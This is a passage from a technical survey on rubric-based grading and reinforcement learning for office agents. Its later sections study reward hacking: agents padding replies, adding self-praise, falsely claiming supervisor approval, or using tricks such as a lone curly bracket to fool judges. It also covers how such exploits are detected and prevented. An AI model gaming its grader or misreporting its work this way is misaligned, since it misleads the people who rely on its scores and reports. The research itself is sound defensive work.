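Designers can prepare near-misses only for faults they think of. Real attempts often reveal others, especially when the attempts differ. *RubricCraft* (2026) gives an invented example in which agents must add a column of totals to one sheet of a sales workbook and leave the other sheets unchanged. One agent writes formulas, another pastes in the correct numbers, and a third writes formulas but also restyles a heading on another sheet. The rubric requires correct totals and no changes to other sheets. Comparing the attempts shows that the rubric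 can't distinguish formulas from pasted numbers, and that nobody has decided whether a change of style matters.

When a real attempt fails a criterion, the fault may lie with the agent, the rubric or the task, and someone has to find out which. *WorkGenesis* (2026), which builds practice tasks for office agents, scores a model-written reference deliverable, attributes each unmet criterion to one of these three causes, and repairs only faults in the rubric or the task. Wrongly attributing a failure to the agent leaves a defect in place, and changing a rubric that was not at fault can spoil a fair test.

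Kirgis and colleagues had two language models review failed airline runs in τ-bench. The models could attribute a failure to the benchmark only if the agent had followed the policy and reasonably satisfied the user, and an error in the task best explained the failure. A person should still confirm the important cases. *ARE-bench* has the task's author check every failed criterion. If an agent passes every criterion, the benchmark's task builder rechecks whether the rubric is complete and strict enough, but doesn't try to lower the score by adding requirements that an agent couldn't have inferred.

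### Which policy rules the tasks test

Every task in a set can pass these tests and the set can still neglect most of the company's policy. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, published by IBM researchers in August 2026, measures this in three steps. First, a program marks individual rules in the policy document and gives each one an identifier, and a researcher corrects the result. A judge then reads the marked policy, the user's scenario and any relevant database records, and lists the rules that the user's request would break. Finally, the researchers calculate:

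coverage = rules that at least 3 tasks challenge / all marked rules

A task challenges a rule if the user asks for something the rule forbids, such as removing a passenger from a booking. The researchers didn't count rules that were merely relevant to a task, because most of the policy is relevant to nearly every task, and counting those rules would give almost any benchmark a high score.

The paper applies the measure to the 50 airline tasks in τ³-bench, a later version of τ²-bench that corrects earlier mistakes. Coverage was 31% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 46% with GPT-5.4. A rule counts as covered only if at least three tasks challenge it, so low coverage does not establish the paper's conclusion that a substantial share of the rules goes unchallenged. The judges found an average of 0.38 and 0.60 violations per task, or about 19 and 30 in total, so at most 6 or 10 rules could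 have reached the threshold.

The judges also rated whether each task's expected behaviour followed the policy. On a scale of 1 to 10, τ³-bench averaged 5.28 with Claude as the judge and 3.80 with GPT-5.4. τ³-bench usually states only the right outcome, and the judges deducted points for every required step that the answer left out, so these low scores don't show that its answers are wrong.

The results for model-written tasks are more worrying. The researchers found five recurring faults in low-scoring airline tasks: invented steps, failure to collect required information, missing confirmations, wrong compensation and forbidden actions. In one task, a customer asks to change a passenger's name on an existing booking and asks about refunds. The expected behaviour includes offering travel insurance, although the policy allows insurance only at the time of booking. A rubric based on that answer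 would penalise an agent for following the policy.

One author rated 50 tasks to check the judges. The rank correlations between these ratings and the judges' scores were between 0.32 and 0.67, and were highest for the number of violations. The judges' scores are therefore good enough to identify tasks for a second look, but not to discard tasks automatically.

The coverage measure also leaves out many of an agent's own duties. The judge ignores rules about the agent's conduct unless the user's request would break them or asks the agent to break them. If Harbour Dental only asked for a refund, the rule requiring a supervisor's approval wouldn't count as challenged, even though it is the most important rule in the task.

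For a company's own tasks, the clause records provide a better basis for counting. The designers can list the situations in which each clause gives a different answer and make sure that at least one task covers each. For the approval clause, they would need four complaints:

- a $140.00 credit, which needs no approval;
- a $180.00 credit that the billing system hasn't flagged as a duplicate, which does;
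- a $180.00 credit that the system has flagged, which falls under the exception;
- an unflagged $180.00 credit when no supervisor is available, which the agent must leave pending.

An agent that always asks for approval could pass the second and fourth complaints without understanding the rule. The first and third would reveal the mistake if their rubrics penalise needless requests.

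## What training on rubric scores has achieved

Once a task and its verifier have passed these tests, developers can use the scores to train an agent. Most of the results below used GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which scores each rollout relative to other attempts at the same task, so how much the agent learns from a rollout depends on those attempts.

### How GRPO turns scores into an update

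GRPO converts the reward Rᵢ for rollout i into an advantage:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose four rollouts of the billing task score 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0 under the gated average. The first three request approval and stop while it is still pending, and all three swap the $180.00 and the $56.40 in the reply to Harbour Dental. Two of them also describe the pending credit as posted, which lowers their scores by another 0.1. The fourth posts the credit without approval and scores 0. The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.363.

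| Rollout | Reward | Reward minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps the amounts | 0.9 | 0.275 | 0.76 |
| Swaps the amounts, misdescribes the credit (two rollouts) | 0.8 | 0.175 | 0.48 |
| Posts the credit without approval | 0 | −0.625 | −1.72 |

The update then raises or lowers the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) the agent wrote in a rollout, in proportion to that rollout's advantage. In this example, it makes requesting approval more likely and posting without approval much less likely. Most versions of GRPO also use clipping, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability.

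### What partial credit buys and what it costs

None of the four rollouts is a strict pass, so conjunction would score all of them 0. Every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing from the group. Groups like this are common when strict passes are rare. If an agent passes once in 100 attempts, about 85% of groups of 16 contain no pass.

Partial credit gives the model something to learn from, but it also rewards mistakes. All three rollouts that swapped the amounts have positive advantages, so the update makes swapping them more likely. If the fourth rollout had been flawless, the two 0.8 rollouts would have had negative advantages, but the 0.9 rollout would still have had a positive one (0.30).

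Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences. If the rewards were 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, the best rollout would have an advantage of 1.73, about as large as the penalty for the unapproved credit in the first group. If the extra 0.1 came from one wrong verdict by the judge, the whole update would result from that error. A mistaken strict pass has the same effect under conjunction, but the judge would have to wrongly pass every criterion the rollout failed.

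### CoreCraft: training in a simulated company

Surge AI tried training with partial credit in CoreCraft, a simulated online seller of PC parts with more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. In *EnterpriseGym CORECRAFT* (version 3), Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GLM 4.6 on 1,000 customer-support tasks and kept another 150 for testing. The model went through the training tasks once, with 16 rollouts per task, each in its own copy of the company. The reward was the fraction of criteria met.

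The third version gives these results. The CoreCraft row shows strict passes, and the other benchmarks use their own grading.

| Test | What it covers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreCraft, held-out tasks | Support work in the same company | 25.37% | 36.76% |
| τ²-Bench Retail | Customer service for another retailer | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon | Long tasks across 32 applications | 18.8% | 25.6% |
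| BFCL Parallel | Several function calls in one turn | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| BFCL Simple | Single function calls | 91.5% | 93.5% |

The fifth version, *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, repeats the main figures in its abstract. The third version gives the Toolathlon gain as 6.2 points in the introduction but 6.8 in the abstract and tables.

Training added about 17 strict passes on the 150 held-out tasks. The trained model scored higher than Claude Opus 4.5 (33.49%) and nearly matched GPT-5.1 (36.86%). However, it had trained on 1,000 tasks in the same company with the same tools, so the comparison doesn't show that it would be a better support agent elsewhere. The paper reports only one training run and gives no margin of error for the held-out scores.

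The researchers also compared rollouts of the same tasks before and after training. One task asked for orders that a customer had placed after opening a support ticket, within a 30-day window. The untrained model compared the times inconsistently, while the trained model compared full dates and times and kept only the orders inside the window. Examples like this suggest that the model learned to apply conditions more carefully, but they don't show how often it did.

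On Toolathlon, the model attempted each of the 108 tasks three times. Training raised the number of tasks it solved at least once from 32 to 38 and the number it solved every time from 10 to 19, so much of the benefit came from solving tasks more reliably. The trained model also took more turns per task (33.2 on average, up from 27.9), perhaps because it checked its work more.

Mehta and colleagues say the Toolathlon gains were broadest in tasks structured like CoreCraft's, such as those that combine data retrieval with constraints. Their breakdown by category gives only the trained model's scores, so readers can't check the claim.

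### What the judge saw, and what nobody tested

The third version says the judge grades the agent's final response, although a caption refers to judging completed rollouts. In the ComplexConstraints paper, Mehta and colleagues identify the judge as GPT-5 mini. If the judge read only the final response, it would miss a false claim about a return or a wrong refund that the agent didn't mention there.

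The held-out CoreCraft scores would share this blind spot, but τ²-Bench's database checks would not.

The rubrics' contribution is harder to determine. The researchers credit varied tasks, expert-written rubrics and realistic workflows, but they trained on only one version of the environment. They leave comparisons with simpler rubrics, synthetic tasks and a less complex company to future work. They also didn't train with a conjunction reward. The untrained model already passed about a quarter of the held-out tasks, so many groups of 16 might have contained a strict pass, and partial credit may not have been necessary.

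These gaps matter more because Surge AI has a commercial interest in a suite of such environments. An independent team could test the claim by training the same model on the same tasks with a different reward.

*Beyond Static Evaluation* (Arora, Nigam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar environment from Uber, AgenticAI-Supervisor, a platform for running and grading simulated office tasks. Its reward combines checks on the final state, rules about forbidden changes, a score for efficient tool use and a language-model judge. The case study describes a customer-support agent's tools and tasks but gives no scores for a model before and after training.

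Arora and colleagues report that when the reward covered only the outcome, about 40% of the episodes that earned a positive reward misrepresented a constraint, and about 3.8% of episodes contained fabrications. They don't say which model produced the episodes, how many there were or how they identified the errors. They refer readers to the case study for details, but the case study doesn't contain them.

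### ComplexConstraints: training on written answers

Surge AI's other training result involves no tools or company records. Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on about 900 ComplexConstraints prompts and tested it on the remaining 100 or so. The reward was again the fraction of criteria met. The average share of criteria met rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, or from about 11 to 14 criteria on a typical rubric of 19. A high score is much easier to reach on this measure than on the strict pass rate, which the paper doesn't report for this model.

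A Qwen3 model about 60 times larger, without this training, met 73.9% of the rubric criteria. The researchers say that 1,000 expert-written examples closed the gap between the two sizes "on this capability". That qualification matters because the small model was trained on prompts and rubrics written by the same people who wrote the test.

The trained model also did better on two other benchmarks:

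| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF, overall | 28.2% | 36.6% |
| AdvancedIF, following a system prompt | 22.5% | 34.9% |
| MultiChallenge, overall | 41.1% | 51.2% |
| MultiChallenge, remembering earlier instructions | 23.6% | 45.7% |

MultiChallenge tests conversations, but every training prompt was a single message. Mehta and colleagues suggest that keeping track of 19 requirements in one message takes the same skill as keeping track of requirements that arrive one at a time. They haven't tested this explanation. If it is right, training on single messages could help office agents, which often receive instructions in stages.

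The 8.4-point gain on AdvancedIF is larger than the 6.7 points that the benchmark's developers achieved by training with model-written rubrics. This is only weak evidence that expert rubrics make better rewards, because the two studies used different models and training methods. The ComplexConstraints result also comes from a single training run, and Mehta and colleagues warn that the exact size of the gains could differ in another run.

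### Giving credit to the right steps

All of these runs gave each rollout one score, so the update treated its good and bad steps alike. The billing agent that posted the credit without approval may have looked up the bill correctly, but the rollout's advantage of −1.72 makes the lookup less likely too. Determining which steps contributed to a good or bad score is called credit assignment.

*DRACO*, a method from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and IBM, uses the judge's explanations to do this. It is designed for tasks that have no program to check the outcome:

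1. A judge (GPT-5.4) drafts criteria from the task's instruction, then adds more after reading each rollout in the group.
2. The judge merges the proposals into one rubric without duplicates.
3. For each rollout, the judge marks every criterion as passed, failed or not applicable, and cites the steps responsible.
4. The system drops any criterion that no rollout failed, because it doesn't help to tell the rollouts apart.

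If a rollout passes p of the remaining criteria and fails f, its reward is (p − f) / (p + f). GRPO turns these rewards into advantages in the usual way, and DRACO then divides each advantage among the rollout's steps.

The quality of step j, written Qⱼ, is the share of the criteria citing that step that the rollout passed. A step that no criterion cites gets the average quality of the cited steps. The step's weight wⱼ is Qⱼ if the rollout's advantage is positive, and 1 − Qⱼ if it is negative. With nⱼ tokens in step j, N tokens in all the steps together and W as the sum of the weights, the advantage for each token in step j is:

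aⱼ = Aᵢ × N × wⱼ / (nⱼ × W)

For example, suppose the rollout with the unapproved credit has four steps of 100 tokens each.

| Step | Quality | Weight | Advantage per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the bill | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Post the credit | 0 | 1 | −4.59 |
| Reply to Harbour Dental | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.29 |
| Write to Dana | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is the same as if all 400 tokens had an advantage of −1.72, but the update now neither rewards nor penalizes the lookup and the message to Dana. Dividing by nⱼ prevents a long step from getting more of the credit or blame just for being long.

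DRACO also reduces one of the problems with partial credit. In the rollout that scored 0.9, the judge would cite the reply as the reason for failing the explanation criterion. If no other criterion cites the reply, the reply's weight is 0 and the update no longer makes the swapped amounts more likely. It doesn't make them less likely either, because a step's advantage can't have the opposite sign from the rollout's.

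### Comparing rewards on the same tasks

DRACO's developers trained Qwen3.6-27B on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of nine everyday apps, with six rollouts per task. AppWorld has programs that test whether each task is complete. The researchers kept these tests out of DRACO's rewards and used them only to measure its results. For comparison, they also trained the same model with the test results as rewards and with random rewards.

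The table shows average success rates. AppWorld's challenge set includes apps that don't appear in training, and none of the models were trained on τ-bench's banking tasks.

| Training reward | AppWorld, normal | AppWorld, challenge | τ-bench Banking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 69.4% | 49.7% | 15.8% |
| Random rewards | 74.0% | – | – |
| AppWorld's test results | 80.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| One fixed rubric | 81.1% | 60.5% | 19.4% |
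| One fixed rubric, with step credit | 81.9% | 59.4% | 18.7% |
| New rubrics for each group | 82.1% | 59.3% | 19.7% |
| New rubrics with step credit (full DRACO) | 85.3% | 61.5% | 20.4% |
| Full DRACO, with the model as its own judge | 81.1% | 61.0% | 21.1% |

Training with random rewards raised the normal score by 4.6 points, so an improvement after training doesn't prove that the model learned anything from the reward. This is why the comparisons missing from the CoreCraft paper matter. DRACO's gain of 15.9 points is well above the gain from random rewards.

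Training on rubric rewards also worked slightly better than training on AppWorld's own tests. One possible reason is that the tests only pass or fail a rollout, so a group in which all six rollouts pass provides no training signal, whereas rubric scores can still differ within the group. The result may not hold for every model. With the older Qwen2.5-32B, DRACO raised the normal score from 35.7% to 62.9%, but SALT, a method that uses the test results to assign credit to individual steps, reached 66.2%.

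The simplest design, one fixed rubric with one score per rollout, accounts for 11.7 of the 15.9 points of improvement. New rubrics and step credit clearly helped on the normal set, but much less on the challenge set. There, full DRACO solved 43.9% of tasks in all three attempts, compared with 45.6% for the fixed rubric alone. A company with a good rubric could reasonably start with one score per rollout and add step credit later.

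The fixed rubric became less useful in longer training. Within about 25 updates, the agent was meeting around 95% of the rubric's criteria, which left few differences in score for GRPO to learn from. Grading with new rubrics continued to reveal faults. Agents trained on the new rubrics also met 91.3% of the fixed criteria, even though they weren't trained on them.

As with CoreCraft, training improved the DRACO model's consistency more than the range of tasks it could solve. On AppWorld's normal set, the share of tasks that it solved in all three attempts rose from 47.6% to 72.8%, while the share that it solved at least once rose by only 3.9 points. Unlike the CoreCraft model on Toolathlon, the DRACO model took fewer turns after training, and its average on the normal set fell from 18.7 to 14.7.

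The transfer to customer service is modest. τ-bench Banking has 97 tasks, so DRACO's gain of 4.6 points amounts to between four and five tasks, and the differences among the rubric rewards are too small to rank them. Qwen2.5-32B improved by less than one task, from 3.4% to 4.0%.

The judge cost $1,607 for 100 updates, or about 17 cents per rollout. When the model judged its own rollouts instead, the cost fell to $316, and training still matched or beat the test-based reward on all three benchmarks. In a simpler version of this self-judging, the model was more lenient than GPT-5.4, passing 30.4% of the criteria that GPT-5.4 failed and failing only 1.3% of those that GPT-5.4 passed. This leniency did little harm here, but longer training would give the agent more chances to exploit it.

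The researchers compared final checkpoints from single training runs, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs. They also didn't have people check whether the judge cited the right steps. The higher scores on the normal set suggest that the citations were useful, but don't show that they were accurate.

### Learning from groups with no success

*TRCA* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses the other problem in long tasks, groups in which every rollout fails. Early in the training of a small model, 96.5% of sampled rollouts failed, and 85.6% of groups contained no success. Yet 72.2% of the actions in the failed rollouts gave useful information, for example because they were valid or brought the task closer to completion.

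Their method, TRCA (transition-wise rubric credit assignment), grades the change that each action causes. Before training, a language model writes a list of items for each type of task, in three categories:

- **Evidence:** the action reveals a fact that the task needs.
- **Execution:** the action completes something that the task requires.
- **Invalidity:** the environment can't carry out the action.

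Evidence and execution items add to a step's reward, and invalidity items reduce it. The system uses what it can observe in the environment to determine which items apply, without calling a judge model during training.

If an item paid out every time, an agent could collect points by repeating a useful action. TRCA therefore calculates two rewards. The "foundational" reward F counts every item that a step satisfies, while the "breakthrough" reward B counts an evidence or execution item only the first time. The step's reward is:

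r = (1 − λ) × F + λ × B

Suppose λ has its usual value of 0.8 and opening Harbour Dental's bill satisfies an evidence item worth 0.1. Opening it the first time earns 0.1, and opening it again earns 0.02. Although the repeat still earns something, the researchers found that removing F altogether (λ = 1) lowered the success rate on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks described in text, from 92.0% to 88.3%.

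TRCA adds these step rewards to the reward for completing the task. It then compares steps that different rollouts took in similar situations, as the earlier method GiGPO does. When no rollout in a group succeeds, GRPO's comparison of whole rollouts provides no training signal, but comparing steps still does.

The researchers tested the method on ALFWorld and on WebShop, where an agent looks for a product that matches a description. The table shows success rates for two sizes of Qwen2.5, averaged over three runs.

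| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.9% | 71.4% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 65.0% | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| GraphGPO | 91.7% | 75.5% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| TRCA | 92.0% | 78.4% | 94.5% | 83.8% |

Comparing TRCA with GiGPO best shows what the rubric items contribute, because both methods compare steps in similar situations. TRCA scored 3.7 to 5.3 points higher on ALFWorld and 11.0 to 13.4 points higher on WebShop. GraphGPO, which gives steps credit according to how they connect to successful outcomes, scored much closer to TRCA, and the difference between them on ALFWorld is within the variation between runs. On seven sets of questions that require a search engine, TRCA averaged 45.4% with a 3B model and 48.4% with a 7B model, compared with 43.5% and 47.3% for the best competing method.

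None of these tests involves company policy, and an action's effect on a household or a shopping page is easier to recognise than the quality of an email. Unlike DRACO, TRCA also needs a reward for the finished task. In the billing task, the verifier could supply that reward, and the step items could cover events the software records, such as opening the bill or requesting approval. An agent that did both and then stopped would still receive credit for those steps.

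## How agents learn to satisfy the grader instead of the task

A billing agent that requests approval and then stops earns some reward without resolving the complaint. Researchers call it reward hacking when training raises a score without improving the work the score is meant to measure. The agent doesn't have to plan this, because training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely regardless of why it scores well.

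### Missing criteria and mistaken verdicts

Suppose one reply to Harbour Dental correctly explains the $180.00 and the $56.40, then adds two pages of general advice and an invented estimate of next month's usage charge. No criterion penalizes padding or invented estimates, so even a perfect judge gives the reply full marks. Another reply attributes "part of the disputed amount" to a duplicate charge and "the rest" to extra usage. The criterion requires both figures, but a careless judge marks it as met.

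Correcting the two scores requires both a more accurate judge, to fail the vague reply, and a criterion against invented estimates, to fail the padded one.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe a judge's score as a sum:

J = q + B + ε

Here q is the true quality of the work, B is what the judge's biases add, and ε is random noise. Reward hacking occurs when the average of B rises during training while the average of q stays level or falls.

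Noise in the judge's scores largely cancels out over many updates because it favours different replies at different times, whereas a bias rewards the same feature every time. Suppose four replies are equally good, but one contains the sentence "I have fully resolved your complaint" and the judge adds 0.1 for it. GRPO turns that small difference into a large advantage, so the update makes the sentence more likely. Once every reply contains the sentence, it no longer affects the advantages, but nothing in the training removes it.

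A gap in the rubric can have much the same effect. A longer reply has more chances to satisfy a criterion, and the rubric doesn't deduct points for the extra length, so padding can raise the score even though the judge doesn't reward it directly.

### When the training score and a stronger judge part

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI studied mistaken verdicts and incomplete rubrics separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini to supply the reward in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers, but its grades were not used in training. On answers from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria.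 GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of both.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the training judge had newly accepted since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel judges rejected.

| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

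With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. HealthBench scores followed the same pattern. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B finished at 0.316. Exploitation rose similarly in models with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with GPT-4o-mini, so using a larger agent doesn't avoid the problem.

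A language model sorted the 53,447 mistaken credits by cause. In 36% of them, the judge gave credit for meeting only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, it credited something the answer didn't state, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same.

The vague reply to Harbour Dental exploits the most common of these weaknesses. The repaired explanation criterion joins two amounts with "and", so a weak judge may accept an answer that includes only one of them. A program could first check that both amounts appear in the reply, and the judge could then decide whether the agent attributed them correctly.

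Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's grades are not ground truth. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, the panel's members scored 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria. GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80, roughly as close to the experts as the panel members, so some of the credits counted as its mistakes may have been right. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 on the medical answers and 74.5 on the science ones. This gap of a few points on fixed answers became large when a model trained against the judge for hundreds of steps.

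### Accurate verdicts on an incomplete rubric

Even in the run with the better judge, the panel preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of the prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, training improved completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

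The rubrics' weighting is a likely explanation. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of the first kind, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the second kind, down from 51.6%. This is a correlation, and the researchers didn't test this explanation by training on a rebalanced rubric.

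The instructions for judging without a rubric probably also widened the gap, because they required judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is reasonable for medical advice.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found a similar reversal with different models and judges. Training Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical criteria raised its score on HealthBench's detailed rubrics from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. The trained model answered the prompt "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text.

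The damage varied by type of work. In blind comparisons without a rubric, two judges preferred the untrained model's medical answers, but both preferred the trained model for dialogue and creative or practical writing. They disagreed about science. Whether a rubric's gaps do harm seems to depend on how much the omitted qualities matter for that work.

### Planting a bias to see when the agent finds it

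In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly when hacking starts, because the score combines q and B into one number. Wang and colleagues separated them by adding a known bias. One judge scored each answer against its rubric, and another added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer contained a chosen feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise, or a set format. They trained the agent, Qwen3-4B, on the sum. Qwen3.5-27B served as both judges, and the prompts came from HealthBench and from VerInstruct, a collection of instruction-following tasks.

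The researchers dated the start of hacking to the first training step at which two measures had both passed their thresholds: the gap between the total score and the rubric score, and the share of high-scoring answers containing the feature. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

| Planted bias | Start on VerInstruct | Start on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Step 116 | Step 91 |
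| Blessings | No hacking | Step 68 |
| Set format | Step 301 | No hacking |
| Self-praise | Step 478 | Step 460 |

The agent tended to find a bias sooner if the favoured feature already appeared more often in good answers than in poor ones. Early on, self-praise appeared mostly in poor answers, so training for quality worked against it. In most runs, the feature spread quickly once hacking began. The set format spread more slowly, probably because Qwen3-4B produced it correctly only 66% of the time even when asked to.

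Hacking also made the model less capable. Training without a planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. On Arena-Hard, a general chat benchmark, several of the models that learned to hack scored about as well as the original, so the loss could easily go unnoticed in general testing.

Real judges have many biases at once, and a bonus of 0.5 is large. The experiment also can't detect gaps in the rubric, because it measures true quality with another judge applying the same rubric.

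### Predicting which weakness comes first

A developer who tests a judge before training may find a dozen weaknesses and have time to fix two. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose ranking them by exposure:

exposure = N × p × f

Exposure is N × p × f, where N is the number of replies per training step, p is how often the untrained agent produces the pattern, and f is how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose the billing agent writes 256 replies per step. If one reply in 1,000 contains an instruction to the judge and the judge wrongly accepts 90% of these, the exposure is about 0.2 rewarded replies per step. If 2% of replies contain a false claim that a supervisor approved the credit and the judge wrongly accepts 30% of them, the exposure is about 1.5. The false approval is the more urgent problem, although the judge accepts it less often.

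The researchers tested the idea on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. A judge compared each answer with the correct one, and 14 known tricks could fool some judges. One trick was to answer with only an opening curly bracket. The agent began exploiting a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest f in only 6 and the highest p in only 2.

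All 12 runs used hard problems. Few answers in a group earn a reward on such problems, so a wrongly accepted one gets an advantage about 2.6 times as large as on the easy problems. If the same holds for office work, mistaken passes would do the most damage on hard tasks with strict gates, where nearly every rollout scores zero.

When the researchers added a rule rejecting the winning trick, another took over, so the rule delayed hacking by only 10 or 20 steps. Exposure predicts only which trick takes over first. In several runs, a trick that the judge accepted more readily later replaced it.

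The agent had only 1.5 billion parameters and almost never used these tricks on its own, so Lyu and colleagues added examples of them to its earlier training data. These made up about a quarter of the examples in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in a smaller test. In that smaller test, exposure predicted the first exploit in all six runs. Without the added examples, the agent did not hack within 300 steps. The method also needs a list of tricks to count, which nobody has for a new billing task.

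### Stronger judges, for training or only for audits

The simplest defence against mistaken verdicts is a more accurate training judge. In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, using one ended the upward trend in exploitation and cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95. The remaining loss suggests that a more accurate judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

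In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) put the price of their stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, at about 20 times that of GPT-4o-mini. They therefore used the cheaper judge for every rollout and the stronger one only for an audit every 20 steps. In the medical run with Qwen3-8B, the two judges' scores rose together until about step 240. The stronger judge's score then fell from its peak of 31.2%, while the cheaper judge's rose to 72%.

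A gap between two judges' scores is weak evidence that an agent is exploiting the grader, since one judge may be stricter. One score falling while the other rises is better evidence, because a fixed difference in strictness can't cause that. An audit needs a judge that doesn't share the training judge's weaknesses, but models from different companies often make the same mistakes. It would help to have people grade a small sample at each audit and to include a comparison made without the rubric, which can reveal gaps that no judge using the rubric will find.

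### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout, the method that gives the paper its name, ignores a random part of each rubric when calculating the reward. The ignored criteria change at every training step but are the same for all rollouts in a group, so their scores stay comparable. An agent can't rely on a shortcut for one criterion if that criterion often doesn't count. The judge still grades the full rubric, so the method requires no extra judging.

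The table gives the stronger judge's score for Qwen3-8B. "Late average" covers steps 400 to 600.

| Share of criteria dropped | Medical, peak | Medical, late average | Science, peak | Science, late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best overall. In the medical runs, dropping 60% lowered the average late in training to half a point below that of ordinary training, probably because too few criteria remained to cover the task. The researchers also tried giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the rollouts, but this did worse than leaving the rubric unchanged.

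Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. On the science questions, even the best dropout run lost 16.4 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 21.5 points for ordinary training. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have given 67.5%, far better than the late average with dropout. However, a developer needs the stronger judge to find that peak. The experiment also used only one run per setting, and the gains on medical questions were small.

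Dropping criteria at random works poorly when two of them overlap, because the remaining one still rewards the same trick. If each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, which improved the results at every model size.

For office work, mandatory criteria should probably be exempt from random removal. Suppose rollout A explained the bill incorrectly, while rollout B posted the credit without approval and set the wrong priority. If a random draw removed the approval criterion and its gate, A's gated average would be 0.857 and B's would be 0.875, so B would rank first for that training step despite skipping approval.

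### Criteria for what the agent should avoid

Rubrics that mostly reward content need some criteria that penalise faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested a version of this by grouping related criteria and giving each group a "failure clause", which cancels the group's points if the answer commits a fault such as delaying urgent care. Before training, adding a needless high-risk test to an answer raised the reward by 0.3 points under a weighted sum, but lowered it by 1.4 points with grouping alone and by 5.8 points with failure clauses.

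Training on this reward raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. Grouping alone accounts for most of the recovery, so the failure clauses seem to have added little on this measure. Some simpler remedies did no better. Answers that were 42% shorter scored about the same on the physicians' criteria. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model restored the score only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

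The main drawback is the time it takes to write such criteria, and each covers only a fault that somebody foresaw. Stress tests such as those by Qin and colleagues, and repairs before training such as *RubricArmor* (2026), can reveal some faults that nobody foresaw. In the billing rubric, the criterion "the reply contains no estimate that the records don't support" would catch the invented usage charge. The rubric should also keep its criteria for completing the work, because an empty reply would satisfy this one.

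### Checks as anchors

An agent has less to gain from persuading the judge if its points depend on a fact that persuasion can't change. *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to questions about very long collections of documents. Besides the reward for a correct answer, a response earned points for naming the people, places or things that link the clues. An agent could have earned those points by listing every name in the documents, so the researchers awarded them only when the final answer was correct.

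A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 59.0 across five benchmarks, against 53.7 when only the correct answer earned a reward. The anchored points therefore helped, but this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the anchor. A language model compared each answer with the known one, so the anchor wasn't strictly an executable check.

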